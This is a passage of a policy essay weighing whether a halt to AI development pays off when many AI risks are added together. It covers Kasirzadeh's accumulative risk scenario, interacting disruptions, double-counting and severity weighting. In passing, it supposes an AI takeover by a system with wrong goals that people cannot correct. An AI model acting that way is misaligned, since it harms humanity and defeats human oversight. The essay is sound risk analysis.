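In the faster case, the best halt lasts about three and a half years. If each halving took only six months, the best halt would last just under two years, because most of the gain would come early. In the slow case, no halt is worthwhile. Bostrom similarly finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favor an early launch.

Nobody knows which case is realistic. In one of Gan's scenarios, a developer does safety research before resuming development, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. But those figures are based on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan says nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. It is even harder to measure how much a month of lawmaking reduces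 the chance of a coup.

### Smaller disruptions that interact

The sum also assumes that the dangers don't make one another worse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) thinks they might. She calls an existential risk decisive if a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by superintelligence, destroys humanity or its prospects. In an accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

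She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake news has made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch almost everyone, and AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and countries too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate are drawn into wars. Society might have survived any one of these problems.

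Suppose two independent disruptions each have a 10 percent chance of happening. Either one alone causes a collapse 1 percent of the time, but both together cause one half the time. Adding the separate risks gives 0.2 percent, but the interaction raises the true risk to about 0.68 percent, most of which comes from cases where both happen. Halving the chance of one disruption lowers the true risk by about 0.29 percentage points, nearly six times the 0.05 points calculated by adding the risks separately.

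Interaction among these risks could make a halt worth more than its separate effects suggest, but it may also favor other measures. Most of the disruptions in Kasirzadeh's scenario come from AI systems already in wide use, which a training halt would not remove. A halt that caused a recession would add another disruption. Kasirzadeh recommends central control for superintelligence, but for accumulative risks she wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share warnings.

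She also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the world is now much more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local problem can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. Connections also let countries send one another vaccines and money.

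In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne need a more complicated model of how AI might threaten humanity. That seems right, but such a model would need more numbers that nobody has. An advocate who argues for a halt because risks interact should at least name the disruptions that reinforce each other and explain which of them the halt would prevent.

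### Errors in adding up the risks

It is easy to count the same harm twice. A president who uses AI to stay in office for life belongs in the row for seizure of power, but someone could also count him under gradual disempowerment. If 2 of the 5 points for disempowerment are cases already counted as seizure of power, the halt averts 4.1 points instead of 4.9.

An advocate also needs to weight harms by severity before adding them. If the advocate added a 20 percent chance of severe job loss and assumed a halt would avert three-tenths of it, the total would rise by 6 points and more than double, even though a government can relieve unemployment with money but can't revive people killed in a pandemic. If severe job loss is one-fiftieth as bad as the other catastrophes, it should add only 0.12 points.

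The risks may also require different kinds of halt. A halt guards against war only if rivals join it, against a pandemic only if every leading developer does, and against a coup only if it binds the government. If one country halted alone and exempted its army, it might reduce none of these three risks. That would leave at most the 2 points from disempowerment, which the downsides of a four-year halt would cancel at 0.5 points a year. A halt that addressed every risk would be global, bind governments and probably restrict some uses of existing models, so its downsides would be much greater than that.

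The hardest error to notice is treating guesses as measured frequencies. Growiec and Prettner break the risk of doom into four probabilities, for which they know of no expert estimates, so they supply illustrative numbers. Setting all four at 50 percent gives a total of about 19 percent. The total is about 20 percent if transformative AI is certain to arrive, with a 30 percent chance of takeover, a 30 percent chance that it then has the wrong goals and a 50 percent chance that people can't correct it later. Because such different assumptions give similar totals, people can agree on the total and still disagree about what a halt would change.

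Mistakes in such guesses may not cancel out, because one person's optimism or pessimism can affect all of them. If every chance in the example were three times too high, the halt would avert only 1.6 points, less than the loss from a four-year halt. A long list can also produce a large total from very little evidence. Adding ten catastrophes, each with a 0.5 percent chance that a halt would cut by four-tenths, would raise the total by 2 points even if nobody had studied any of them.

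### Whether many reasons make a stronger case

Having several reasons can still protect an advocate against being wrong about one of them. In the example, removing any one catastrophe leaves at least 2.9 points, more than the 2 points lost to a four-year halt. Removing both disempowerment and war leaves 1.9, and the case narrowly fails.

The protection looks even better if each ground could justify a halt by itself. If each ground rested on five independent premises, each 80 percent likely to be true, it would have a 33 percent chance of being sound. With five such grounds, all independent of one another, the chance that at least one is sound would be 86 percent.

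But the grounds aren't independent, because they share the premises that a halt can hold and that the time is worth gaining. If the other three premises differ from ground to ground, the chance that at least one case succeeds is 0.8² × (1 − (1 − 0.8³)⁵), or about 62 percent, which is still nearly twice the chance for a single ground.

An advocate who adds up small risks gets only part of this advantage, because they have conceded that no single risk justifies a halt. Each risk that turns out not to be real narrows the margin by which the total outweighs the halt's downsides, and if rivals won't keep to the halt, most of the arguments fail together.
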